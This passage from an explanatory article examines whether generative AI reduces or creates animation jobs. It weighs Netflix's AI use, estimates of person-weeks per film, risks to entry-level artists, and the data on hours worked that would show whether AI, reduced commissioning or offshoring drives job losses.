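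Animators were also already struggling during the 2024 contract talks, when Action Network's petition *Give Animation Guild members a fair contract!* described "unprecedented levels of unemployment". AI can't have caused much of that unemployment, because its animation was still poor.

It could be causing more now. According to continentalwire, Netflix says it used generative AI on roughly 300 titles in 2026, mostly after filming, and that AI made 17 minutes of footage for one documentary in half the time and at half the cost. The Damiani brothers blame AI directly for the break-up of their visual effects company. But executives interviewed for McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* thought AI's output was not yet good enough to disrupt the business much, a judgement that will date quickly. There seems to be no public figure for how many animation jobs have been lost to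 AI.

### Whether cheaper films create work

The hopeful argument is that AI could create jobs on films that nobody would otherwise make. If no studio would spend $100 million on Lavie's lion, and AI brings the cost under $10 million, then the artists Arcana hires gain work without any animator losing a job. Most of CVL's executives said that AI had already led to new job titles in their organisations, which gives this view some support. Filmmakers could also spend the savings on better films, with more characters or more attempts at a difficult scene.

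The pessimistic argument starts with films that studios would make anyway. If a company planning ten films can make them with a third of the animators, it has no obvious reason to make thirty. Families have limited time for films, and *Sanxingdui* failed to find an audience even though it was cheap to make. Even Lavie's film might have been made without AI, since people animated *Calamity* for about as much as Arcana plans to spend.

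The hopeful argument depends on how many extra films studios make. By the earlier figures, a Pixar feature takes 16,500 person-weeks and a small AI-assisted film of cinema standard takes about 1,960. As a rough estimate, a studio would have to make between eight and nine of the small films to provide as much work as one Pixar feature. It could make ten for $100 million, so total employment might even rise slightly.

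Animators would do much worse. If they do a fifth of the work on the Pixar film, or 3,300 person-weeks, but only a tenth of the work on each small film, or 196, it would take about 17 small films to make up for one big one. If small films replaced five big ones, it would take about 84 of them to keep animators' total hours level, and this year's record Oscar list has only 38 animated features. The tenth is a guess, and animators' share would rise if Arcana used many more drawings per second. Still, cheap films seem more likely to create work for writers, designers and directors than for animators.

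In 2024 a Guild task force predicted that entry-level jobs were at the greatest risk, according to Kidscreen's *The Animation Guild sounds the alarm on AI's potential* (2024). CVL made the same prediction and warned that studios would later run short of experienced people. Young artists have traditionally learned how a good animator spaces a movement by doing inbetweening and cleanup. Arcana will need someone who can see that the lion's draw is two frames too slow, and if every studio automates the junior work, it is unclear where that person will learn to do so.

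### Data that would settle it

Total employment can't show which argument is right. The amount of animation work in Los Angeles is

work = minutes of animation made × hours of work per minute × Los Angeles's share of those hours

A fall in commissioning lowers the first term, AI mainly lowers the second, the hours per minute, and offshoring lowers the third. If the first term falls by 17% and the others by 5% each, 0.83 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 75%, of the work is left. If the second term falls by 17% instead and the others by 5% each, the total loss is the same, but AI is the main cause.

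| What is happening | Minutes made | Hours per minute, worldwide | Los Angeles's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studios commission less | Fall | Steady | Steady |
| Studios send work abroad | Steady | Roughly steady | Falls |
| AI makes the same films with fewer people | Steady | Fall | Steady |
| AI makes films cheaper and creates work | Rise faster than hours per minute fall | Fall | Steady |

The effects of AI and offshoring on jobs will overlap. AI might bring some work back to Los Angeles if a studio replaces a hundred animators abroad with ten artists there. Local employment would then rise while the number of animation jobs worldwide fell.

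The union's health plan receives contributions based on hours worked, so some of the American data already exists. To be useful, it would have to separate animators from storyboard artists and other jobs, and link their hours to particular films. Studios would also have to disclose the hours they buy from companies abroad. For Arcana, the most useful figures would be the hours each department spent on *The Furry Wild West* and the same figures for a human-animated film of similar length and budget.
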